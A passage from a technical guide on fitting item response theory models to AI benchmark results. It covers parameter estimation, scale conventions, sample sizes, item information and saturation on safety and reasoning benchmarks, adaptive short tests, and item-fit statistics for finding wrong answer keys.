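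The choice between one and two parameters is less clear. On HarmBench, letting 296 items have their own discriminations raised the log-likelihood by about 600. That is enough for the AIC, which requires a rise of about 300, but not for the BIC, which requires about 750. The two criteria disagree on seven of the eight benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose two parameters. They argue that the BIC result comes from its heavy penalty, that likelihood-ratio tests reject equal discriminations on every benchmark, and that the fitted discriminations vary about tenfold within each benchmark. But those tests assume far more respondents than parameters, and here there are far fewer. Some of the tenfold variation is also noise. The researchers also tested whether the same items discriminate well in a second group of models, which would be stronger evidence.

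If the purpose is only to rank models that all answered the same items, the one-parameter formula adds little to the raw scores. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, confirmed on a dataset of online comments that the formula and the raw scores gave identical rankings. Comparing the rankings is also a useful test of the software, because a one-parameter fit to a complete matrix has gone wrong if it changes the order of the models.

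For multiple-choice items, the analyst can fix the lower limit at 1 divided by the number of options instead of estimating it for every item. This assumes that weak models guess evenly among the options, but it adds no parameters.

### Estimating the parameters

The simplest approach, joint maximum likelihood, is to choose the abilities and item parameters that together make the whole matrix most likely, for example with Birnbaum's procedure. But each new model adds another unknown ability, so if the number of items stays fixed, the item estimates remain biased however many models the analyst adds. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids the method for this reason. The bias matters most for short tests. Under the one-parameter formula, joint estimation inflates the spread of the difficulties by a factor of roughly n/(n − 1) for n items, which doubles the spread for a two-item test but increases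 it by less than 0.01% for the 14,042 questions in MMLU.

Marginal maximum likelihood, the standard method in educational testing, leaves abilities out of the first step. It assumes they follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over it. Suppose a model passes an item of difficulty 0 and fails an item of difficulty 1. The table uses the one-parameter formula and only three possible abilities, with weights that approximate a bell curve.

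| Ability | Weight | Chance of this pass and failure | Weight × chance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.73 | 1/6 | 14.1% | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| 0 | 2/3 | 36.6% | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| 1.73 | 1/6 | 27.6% | 4.6% | 14.7% |

The fourth column adds up to 31.3%, the probability of this row for a model of unknown ability. Multiplying such probabilities over all the rows gives a likelihood that depends only on the item parameters. A common way to maximise this likelihood is the EM algorithm. It divides each model among the possible abilities according to the last column, then re-estimates the item parameters as if those shares were real models. It repeats these two steps until the item parameters barely change. The analyst then estimates each model's ability with those parameters held fixed.

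Real fits use a finer grid, such as the 41 ability values in *Microstate Response Model* (2026). That paper describes the bell curve as a working assumption that makes results comparable, not as a fact about the respondents. Fitting several traits on such a grid takes much more computation, since 41 points for each of three traits gives 68,921 combinations. Even with one trait, the fit can fail on large matrices. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tried mirt, a widely used program for this method, on six benchmarks with 2,211 models each. The program failed to converge on the four largest, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items.

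Bayesian sampling treats every ability and item parameter as uncertain. The analyst states a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. The software then draws thousands of complete sets of parameters, and draws a set more often if it fits both the data and the prior. The spread of the draws shows the uncertainty. If model A is ahead of model B in 900 of 1,000 draws, the probability that A is more able is about 90%, given the formula and the prior. Sampling is slow because each draw requires at least one pass through the responses, and testing 1,000 models on MMLU produces 14 million responses.

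Variational inference replaces the sampling with an approximation. It assumes the uncertainty has a simple shape, such as a separate bell curve for each parameter, and adjusts the centres and widths until the approximation is as close as possible. It can process the data in small random batches, which is how *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* fitted its 14 million responses. But separate bell curves ignore that errors in ability and difficulty are correlated, so they tend to be too narrow.

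The evidence on the accuracy of variational inference is mixed. *Fitting Bayesian Item Response Theory Models Using Deep Learning* reports small errors for both sampling and variational inference in its simulations. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, py-irt, a popular variational program, was much less accurate than the alternatives, and they left it out of their tests on real benchmarks. Accuracy may depend as much on the program and its settings as on the method.

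Qu and colleagues propose a faster form of joint estimation. At each step, the method replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current estimate and is never above it elsewhere, so increasing the simpler function can't make the fit worse. The method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative on the six benchmarks. Like other joint methods, it can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so the analyst should run it from several starting points and compare the results.

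Neural estimators use a network to produce the parameters. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained one network to turn a model's identity into an ability and another to turn an item's identity into the parameters of the four-parameter formula. The formula combines the ability and item parameters into a probability of passing, and training adjusts both networks to predict the responses. The networks correctly predicted 80.0% of the responses kept out of training, compared with 72.1% for maximum likelihood. They must be retrained for new items, and the method gives no measure of uncertainty for its estimates.

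The study had only 12 models for 41,871 items. Twelve passes and failures can form only 4,096 patterns, so on average about ten items share each pattern. Nothing in the data distinguishes items with the same pattern, yet the study estimates four parameters for every item. The evidence that its method produces more stable rankings is also weak. Zhou and colleagues split the items in two, ranked the models on each half and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders. Their method scored 1.00 and maximum likelihood 0.97. Twelve models make 66 pairs, so 0.97 means that the two rankings ordered only one pair differently.

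Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran the broadest comparison of these methods. They used item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks to simulate response matrices under three item response formulas, covering 18,000 conditions. They fitted the simulated data with marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling, variational inference and the neural method of Zhou and colleagues. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that could handle large benchmarks gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve.

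### Fixing the origin and the unit

Besides having no natural zero, the ability scale has no natural unit under the two-parameter formula. If the analyst doubles every ability and every difficulty and halves every discrimination, a(θ − b) stays the same, and so does every probability. For example, if a model has an ability of 1.5 and an item has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, this rescaling changes the values to 3, 1 and 1. In both cases a(θ − b) equals 2, so the model's chance of passing the item is the same.

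The analyst therefore has to fix the scale's zero point and unit by convention. Analysts usually fix the average and standard deviation of the abilities, but *Joint Estimation* sometimes fixes the average item parameters instead. Under the one-parameter formula, setting every discrimination to 1 already fixes the unit, so the spread of abilities has to be left free or the fit will misrepresent the data.

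The data also don't determine the direction of the scale. Reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination leaves the probabilities unchanged but puts the worst models at the top. Qu and colleagues prevent this by not allowing negative discriminations. As a result, an item that stronger models fail more often, perhaps because its answer key is wrong, gets a discrimination of zero instead of a negative value that would reveal the problem.

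Papers use different conventions, so their numbers may not be comparable. *Joint Estimation* multiplies discrimination by 1.702 inside the formula, a traditional factor that makes the logistic curve resemble a bell curve's cumulative distribution. A discrimination of 1 in that paper is therefore equivalent to about 1.7 in the formulas used by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Fitting each benchmark separately also gives each its own scale, so an ability of 1 in abstract algebra can't be compared with an ability of 1 in psychology.

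### Why discrimination runs to infinity

Suppose six models have abilities of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the top three pass an item while the bottom three fail it. If the item's difficulty is 0, the probability of this result depends on the item's discrimination.

| Discrimination | Probability of the observed result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 20 | 99.99% |

The likelihood has no maximum because a steeper curve always fits better. The best fit would be a vertical step, which would need infinite discrimination, so software stops at a large discrimination estimate that depends on its settings.

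Such perfect splits are common in small groups. If the item's true discrimination is 1, the six models will split perfectly 37% of the time, with all the passes above all the failures. A benchmark of 1,000 such items would have about 370 with infinite estimated discrimination. An analyst who picked the "most discriminating" items for a shorter test would pick from these, although they are no better than the rest.

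A prior prevents this by making extreme values implausible. Suppose the logarithm of discrimination has a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about 95% of items have discriminations between 0.4 and 2.7. The best estimate for the item in the table is then about 1.4 instead of infinity. With more models, the prior would have less influence on the estimate.

An item that barely discriminates causes the opposite problem, because its difficulty estimate can become extreme. Software often estimates a slope and an intercept, then calculates difficulty as minus the intercept divided by the slope. With an intercept of −0.5, a slope of 0.5 gives a difficulty of 1, but a slope of 0.05 gives 10 and a slope of 0.01 gives 50. On MMLU, *Joint Estimation* found no positive slope for 58 of the 100 college mathematics questions. Those items have no meaningful difficulty.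 The paper reports medians because a single item with a slope just above zero can dominate an average.

### How many models are enough

The error in an item's parameters depends mainly on the number of models, and the error in a model's ability estimate depends mainly on the number of items. *Sample Size and Item Calibration [or Person Measure] Stability* points out that the one-parameter formula treats models and items alike, so the same sample-size requirements apply to both. AI benchmarks usually have many items and few models, so they measure ability much more precisely than item difficulty.

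The next table gives approximate standard errors for items with a discrimination of 1, when abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The calculation treats the abilities and the item's other parameter as known, so real errors will be larger.

| Models | Difficulty, if half the models pass | Difficulty, if 16% pass | Discrimination, if half pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
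| 50 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| 170 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

With 12 models, two items of medium difficulty whose true difficulties are one unit apart would be ranked in the wrong order about 13% of the time. An item with a true discrimination of 1 could easily get an estimate of 0.3 or 1.7. With 170 models, the estimates of both difficulty and discrimination are usable for most purposes. The errors shrink with the square root of the number of models, so halving them takes four times as many models. *Joint Estimation* found that errors shrank at this rate in its simulations for 100 to 1,000 models.

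### Checking stability

The most direct check is to split the AI models into two random halves, fit the item response model to each half separately and compare the estimates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this ten times. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and looked at their discrimination in the other. Without priors, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With a prior on each item's discrimination and intercept, they kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

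Some loss is unavoidable, because the top 25 of several hundred estimates will include some that were high by chance in the first half. The figures without priors show that most of the apparent discrimination of those 25 items was due to chance. The figures with priors are encouraging, but a prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would score 100% on this measure and make the estimates useless for choosing items. The paper reports that its priors left most of the discriminations unchanged, which makes this less of a worry. Comparing the top 25 with the average item in the second half, or correlating the discriminations of all items between the halves, would also help.

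The fit to each half has its own origin and unit. If one half contains a wider range of abilities and the analyst sets both standard deviations to 1, all the discriminations in that half will be larger. This doesn't affect correlations between the halves, but the analyst has to put both fits on a common scale before comparing the estimates.

Sun and colleagues used a weaker check on the difficulties from their 12 models. They left out one model at a time, fitted the other 11, and compared the new difficulties with the originals. The average correlation was at least 0.97 on every benchmark, which they took as support for using 12 models. But each pair of fits shares 11 models. If all items were equally hard and every response were a coin toss, an item's pass rate among 12 models would still correlate at √(11/12), or 0.96, with its pass rate among 11 of them. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore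 little evidence that another 12 models would produce the same difficulties. The check does show that no single model dominates the estimates.

Zhou and colleagues instead refitted their networks on random subsets of the items. When they kept 30%, 50% and 70% of the items, the difficulty estimates correlated with those from the full set at 0.90, 0.74 and 0.95, which they interpreted as stability. But each item kept the same 12 responders in every subset, so its estimates should have changed little. The correlations for discrimination also fell from 0.82 to 0.74 as the subsets grew. These differences between subsets probably reflect the training of the networks more than the items.

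An analyst can also run a small version of the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. The analyst treats the fitted abilities and item parameters as true, uses them to generate new passes and failures for the same number of models and items, fits the new data in the same way, and checks how closely the estimates match the values that produced the data. If the order of the top five models or the list of the most discriminating items changes from one simulated matrix to the next, the real matrix isn't enough to determine it either. Good recovery is weaker evidence that the real estimates are reliable, because real responses may not follow the formula as exactly as the simulated ones do.

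## Find the saturated items and the range where the benchmark still measures

Even when the estimates are stable, a benchmark may measure some models precisely and others hardly at all. Items can't rank the strongest models if nearly every model passes them, or the weakest if nearly every model fails them. Item information measures how much one response to an item narrows the estimate of ability for a model at a given level.

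### Item information and the standard error

As before, a response contributes y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, with y equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Under the two-parameter formula, the slope of this expression with respect to θ is a(y − P), and the ability estimate is the θ at which the slopes of all the items add up to zero. If the total slope changes quickly around that point, only a narrow range of abilities fits the responses well, so the estimate is precise. One item's slope changes at a rate of −a²P(1 − P). Dropping the minus sign gives the item's information:

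I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

As Hofmann and colleagues note, information peaks at θ = b, where it equals a²/4. Under local independence the log-likelihoods of separate items add up, so their information does too, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

SE(θ) = 1/√(I₁(θ) + I₂(θ) + … + Iₙ(θ))

This is a best case, because no unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1 divided by the total information, a general result cited in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026). The formula also assumes that the item parameters are known exactly.

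The next table shows how quickly an easy item loses its value when discrimination is 1.

| Model's chance of passing | Information | Items needed to match one 50% item |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 250 |

An item that every tested model passes belongs near the bottom of this table. The same figures apply to items that are too hard if the first column is read as the chance of failing.

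Higher discrimination makes an item's information curve taller but narrower. An item with discrimination 2 has four times the information of an item with discrimination 1 at its own difficulty, but only two-thirds as much two units of ability away (0.07 against 0.10).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The standard error is 0.20 for a model with an ability of 0, 0.31 at an ability of 2 and 0.75 at an ability of 4. Adding ten items of difficulty 4 cuts the last figure to 0.48, because those ten give more information about that model than the original hundred. The analyst can plot the standard error against ability, mark the tested models on the same plot, and see which are too close together for the benchmark to rank. Items that give almost no information about any tested model are saturated for this group, though an easy one may still be useful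 for a weaker model.

### What happens near a perfect score

The ceiling is easiest to see with 1,000 identical items, again with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. The ability estimate is then the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. The last column shows the estimate with a bell-curve prior that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Items passed | Ability | Standard error | Ability with the prior |
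|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 900 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.17 |
| 957 | 3.10 | 0.16 | 3.03 |
| 990 | 4.60 | 0.32 | 4.24 |
| 998 | 6.21 | 0.71 | 4.96 |
| 999 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.09 |
| 1,000 | No finite estimate | – | 5.25 |

In the middle of the scale, passing one more item raises the ability estimate by 0.004. Going from 998 to 999 items passed raises it by 0.69, which is still less than the standard error of either estimate. A single unlucky answer near the top can therefore lower a model's estimate substantially without being evidence that the model is less capable.

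A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. A model with a 99.7% chance of passing each item would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time, so the data fit any ability above roughly 5.8. The prior turns this range into a single estimate, but doubling the prior's standard deviation moves that estimate from 5.25 to 6.43.

### Can ability separate models that nearly always respond safely?

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimated ability still distinguishes models after their raw safety scores have saturated. Its clearest case is Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues written by people trying to provoke harmful answers. Of 77 models, 67 responded safely to more than 95% of the dialogues. Under the two-parameter formula, the estimated abilities of these 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Two of them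 scored 0.957 and 0.999 but were nearly five units apart in estimated ability.

Those two models probably do differ, since one failed 43 prompts and the other failed one, but the raw scores already show this if we count failures instead of passes. The large gap in ability comes mostly from the logarithm. On the identical items in the table above, the same two scores are 3.8 units apart. The ability estimates rank the models almost exactly as the safety scores do, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 on all six of the paper's benchmarks. So the fit mostly stretches the top of the existing ranking and adds little information about which model is safer.

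Stretching the scale also stretches the errors, and the paper reports the range of abilities without standard errors. If we treat the prompts as interchangeable, models with 0, 6, 17 and 32 failures each differ just enough from the next to be significant at the usual 5% level. The next step would be 51 failures, a score below 95%, so we can distinguish about four levels among the 67 models. Comparing models prompt by prompt can detect smaller differences when they fail the same prompts. If the safer model fails only prompts that the other one also fails, six extra failures are enough to tell the two apart.

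The estimates at the top also depend on the prior, which is the same bell curve as in the table. Each unit is one standard deviation of that prior, not of the 77 models.

Scoring errors also matter more near the ceiling. These responses come from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard where a language model judges each answer. Spagliardi and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it got the judge's highest rating. If the judge wrongly marked down 0.5% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model would fail about five prompts. It would then rank below a less safe model whose answers were all judged correctly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 2.8% of results changed when they repeated Do-Not-Answer. At that rate, 28 results per model would change here, and only 42 failures separate a score of 0.957 from one of 0.999.

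The paper's check of the fit is inconclusive. On Anthropic Red Team, the predicted pass rates of the items were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the observed ones, but the check uses the same data as the fit, and pass rates are easy to predict when most are close to 100%.

Repeating the measurement would be better evidence. An analyst could collect new responses from the 67 models and see whether their order holds. It would also help to split the prompts into two random halves and correlate the two sets of abilities, leaving out the ten weaker models because they would raise the correlation even if the others did not differ. People could regrade the few answers that the judge marked unsafe. The strongest evidence that the separation is real would be models with an ability of 6 resisting harder prompts of the same kind more often than models with an ability of 3.

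### The floor, and how ARC-AGI-3 left it

A benchmark loses precision at the floor just as it does at the ceiling. A model that passes two of the 1,000 identical items has an estimated ability of −6.21 with a standard error of 0.71. Guessing reduces precision at the floor further, because a weak model's passes may be luck. With four answer options, an item two units too hard for a model provides only about a quarter of the information it would without guessing, and an item three units too hard provides an eighth.

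ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. These scores showed that all the models were far below people, but were little help in ranking the models.

Part of that floor came from the harness, the program that connects the model to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI used a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. A score near zero can therefore mean that the test setup prevents a model from using an ability it has.

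In September 2026, a newer model scored well above the floor. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The other, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
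|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the same games, the score rises by 24 points from medium to maximum effort with the standard harness. With the adapter, the scores across these effort settings differ by at most 1.5 points and don't rise steadily, so the benchmark no longer separates the settings.

Astra reached 62.7% with the standard harness, on a benchmark where frontier models had scored under 1% six months earlier, so most of the rise can't be due to the change of harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the harness, which is fair only for the last 37 points.

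The latest results are similar. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with the adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, which requires entries to run offline, scored 72.56%. In nine months, scores on the benchmark have risen from the floor to the ceiling with the adapter, and to the middle of the range with the standard harness.

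### Reopening a saturated test with stricter scoring

Besides adding new items, an evaluator can get away from a ceiling by requiring a model to succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

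The researchers scored the same answers in several ways. The usual score is the share of single tries that are correct. The most lenient is the chance that at least one try succeeds when a model gets four tries at each of the four prompts in a family. The strictest is the chance that all 16 tries succeed. The researchers estimated these chances from the six runs. If five of a prompt's six answers are correct, the chance that four of the six chosen at random are all correct is 1/3. If only four are correct, the chance is 1/15.

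| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The lenient score is saturated even for the weakest model, while the strict one spreads the models widely. Some of that spread is again only a change of scale, because the margins of error grow along with the gaps. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 points on single tries, with a margin of about 2.3 points if the paper's 95% margins are combined as if they were independent. On the strict score, it leads by 11.9 points with a margin of about 7.7, so the stricter scoring turns a borderline difference into a fairly clear one. Astra's strict-score lead over GPT-6.2 Sol is within the margin of error, at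 5.5 points with a margin of about 6.7.

The benefit of an all-or-nothing score over a single try comes from the extra tries. Suppose a model has a 98% chance of succeeding on each try, the tries are independent, and discrimination is 1. The model then has a 72% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. The item information is 0.02 for a single try, 0.27 for the all-or-nothing result, and 0.31 for the 16 separate results. The all-or-nothing score therefore loses a little information but is easy to read. If a model always passes or always fails a given prompt, extra tries on that prompt add no information. GPT-6.2 Astra is close to this case. It solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four tries, and 97.5% on all four.

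Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability, because the models solve nearly every family at least once. That criterion is too lenient to support the conclusion, since a model can meet it without ever solving three of a family's four prompts. In the paper's own breakdown, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs. The other half came from prompts that it got right only some of the time.

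The prompts also aren't a sample of everyday requests, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model in a test panel had failed. This filter removed saturated items from the start. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after prompt collection ended, so the prompts weren't chosen to defeat those 16.

### Adaptive tests and short tests

If most items give little information about a given model, an evaluator can skip them. An adaptive test starts with a rough guess at the model's ability and gives it the most informative item at that level. It then updates the estimate from the response and picks the next item in the same way. The test stops after a fixed number of items or once the standard error is small enough.

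The information formula gives the minimum length of such a test. A standard error of 0.3 requires total information of about 11. An item with discrimination 1 provides at most 0.25, so the test needs at least 45 such items, or at least 12 items with discrimination 2. These minimums assume that every item matches the model's ability exactly.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method, which they call Fluid Benchmarking, on six language models at many points during training. They estimated the item parameters from 102 other models. They then used each model's estimated rank on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. With ten items, the average error was 20.0 places for raw scores on random items, 14.1 for ability estimates on random items, and 10.1 for the adaptive test, so estimating ability and choosing items adaptively each reduced the error. With 500 items,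 the error was 9.1 for raw scores on random items and 8.3 for the adaptive test.

The adaptive test also delayed saturation. Late in the training of OLMo2-7B, its score on 500 random items from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fluctuated around the same level, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. This works only if the benchmark contains hard items to choose from. On the 1,000 identical items above, an adaptive test would be no better than a random one. Hofmann and colleagues also point out that if none of the models used for the fit solved certain items, the fit assigns those items the same maximum difficulty, so those items can't help make fine distinctions among stronger models.

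On safety benchmarks, adaptive selection helps only in some cases. Spagliardi and colleagues left ten models out of the fit and measured how well a small number of items reproduced the full benchmark's ranking of those models. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 38 of 5,694 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
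| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Careful selection reduces the number of items needed from AIR-Bench, a set of prompts covering 314 categories of risk, though the benefit is easy to overrate. Six well-chosen items do much better than six random ones, but 38 random items do almost as well as 38 chosen ones, and running 38 items also takes little compute.

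Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar pattern when they predicted full benchmark scores. With about ten items, the adaptive test's error on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was 18–34% lower than with random items. With 25 items, the advantage fell to 4–21%. With 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They also built three fixed tests of 25 items, each for a group of related benchmarks. In the best case, the typical error was 0.047, compared with 0.062 for random items. In the worst case, it was 0.065, compared with 0.067.

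Random items have a built-in advantage in these comparisons because the target is the full benchmark's raw score or the ranking based on it. The score on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of that raw score and gets closer to it as the sample grows. An adaptive test concentrates on the most discriminating items, which may not be typical of the benchmark, so its results may differ from the raw score, and adding more of these items doesn't necessarily remove the difference.

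Poorly estimated item parameters add to the problem. For SafetyBench, Spagliardi and colleagues set aside ten of their 29 models and used the other 19 to estimate the discriminations of more than 11,000 items.

Both comparisons also make short tests of either kind look better than they are, because the full results include the responses to the short test. A chance failure on the short test counts in both sets of results, so agreement between them doesn't show that another run would produce the same ranking.

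Krumdick and colleagues avoided this by predicting performance on different tasks. They collected responses from 65 models to 109,564 items and fitted an item response model with several abilities. After 16 adaptively chosen items, it predicted a new model's scores on 112 tasks the model had not attempted, with an average error below 7 percentage points. Using 128 items reduced the error only slightly, to below 6 points. That is accurate enough for a rough profile of a model but not for ranking close competitors. Items also differ in how much text a model must process, and by taking this into account the researchers cut the total needed for 7-point accuracy from 141,000 tokens to 22,000.

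### Saturated, mastered or safe

A benchmark is saturated for a particular group of models when its items provide little information at those models' ability levels, so it can no longer separate them. The models may still differ on harder items, under another harness or over repeated tries. A benchmark can saturate at a score below 100%, for example if some answer keys are wrong.

To show mastery of a skill, a model must succeed consistently enough for the purpose on items that represent the skill, including its harder forms. It isn't obvious how consistent is enough. In Kelly and colleagues' study, a single human answer to one of the original prompts was right 90.8% of the time. A person with that chance of being right on each of 16 independent tries would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The researchers didn't test people on repeated tries, so we don't know how far the models'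 strict scores are from human consistency.

The case that GPT-6 Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3 is stronger, because the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored lower with the standard harness, so this mastery still depends on how the system stores its earlier reasoning.

A high score on a safety benchmark may not reflect safety. A model that refuses everything would do very well on HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues also include WMDP, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They count wrong answers as safe, so a model can look safe because it knows little biology.

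Even when a benchmark does measure safe behaviour, a model that scores 99.9% would give about 1,000 unsafe responses to a million similar requests. If the outcomes were independent, someone who sent 1,000 such requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one unsafe response. An attacker can also change the wording after each refusal, which a fixed set of prompts doesn't test. A shortened benchmark has the same limits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues stress that a short test can reproduce the full benchmark's results without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in real use, or that the same items will still be informative for future models.

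## Check for items that do not behave as the fit predicts

Ability estimates and their standard errors are reliable only if the fitted curves describe the responses well. An item with a wrong answer key, or one where passing depends on something other than ability, can push the estimates in the wrong direction. The analyst can look for such items by comparing each response with the fit's prediction.

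### Residuals, outfit and infit

The difference between a response and its prediction is the residual, y − P, where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure and P is the predicted chance of passing. If a model has a 10% chance of passing an item and passes it, the residual is 0.9. Two statistics summarise the squared residuals of one item across all the models:

outfit = average of (y − P)² / [P(1 − P)]

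infit = sum of (y − P)² / sum of P(1 − P)

Here P(1 − P) is the variance of a single response. Both statistics have an expected value of 1, as He, Rubinstein and colleagues (2016) explain in *TopicResponse*, a study of online courses. Values above 1 mean the responses are less predictable than the fit implies, and values below 1 mean they are more predictable. Outfit is highly sensitive to a few very surprising responses, such as a lucky guess by a weak model. Infit gives more weight to models whose ability is close to the item's difficulty.

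The table works through two possible sets of responses to one item by five models.

| Predicted pass rate | Variance | Set A | Squared residual | Set B | Squared residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |
| **Sum** | 0.85 | | 0.45 | | 2.05 |

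In set A, the three strongest models pass and the others fail, which gives an infit of 0.45/0.85 = 0.53 and an outfit of 0.42. In set B, the weakest model passes and the strongest fails, which raises infit to 2.41 and outfit to 3.97. Most of that outfit comes from those two surprising responses, which each contribute 0.81/0.09 = 9 to a total of about 20.

### Why the cut-offs are only rules of thumb

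He and colleagues give 0.7–1.3 and 0.8–1.2 as the usual acceptable ranges, while *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses 0.5–1.5. No single range can suit every benchmark, because how much infit varies by chance depends on the number of models.

With the five models above, an item that follows the fit exactly will have an infit outside 0.5–1.5 about 10% of the time, and outside 0.7–1.3 about 66% of the time. Even the tidiest possible result has an infit of 0.53, which is outside the narrower range. A value as high as 2.41 occurs by chance 2.6% of the time, so about 26 items in a benchmark of 1,000 sound items would have an infit that high. With 100 models spread over the same five pass rates, the standard deviation of infit falls from 0.50 to 0.11. With 1,000 models it is below 0.04, and an infit of 1.15 would be strong evidence of misfit even though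 it is inside most of the ranges.

Simulating data from the fitted parameters, as in the earlier stability check, gives a better cut-off because it shows how much each item's infit varies by chance when the data follow the model.

The formula also affects which items misfit. The one-parameter formula gives every item the same slope, so an item that barely separates weak models from strong ones gets an infit above 1. The two-parameter formula gives that item a low slope (discrimination), and its infit returns to about 1. If the software allows negative slopes, an item with a wrong key can fit almost perfectly, because its curve can fall as ability rises. The analyst therefore has to check the slopes as well as the fit statistics.

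### Finding wrong answer keys

Land and Bikel test directly for curves that fall. They gave their 114 models 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three are multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), a version of MATH, and a version of GSM8K (school maths problems). In the other four (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), a model picks the best of two or more answers to a prompt, and the key is the answer the designers marked as best.

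Land and Bikel first removed 1,822 items, mostly ones on which all the generative models gave the same answer. Bad items could distort the ability scale, so they estimated abilities from the 16,300 items on which passing correlated with accuracy on similar items. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted the four-parameter formula to each of the 19,164 remaining items twice. One fit sets the upper limit d to 1, so the chance of agreeing with the key can only rise with ability. The other sets d to 0, which turns the formula into

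P(pass) = c[1 − σ(a(θ − b))]

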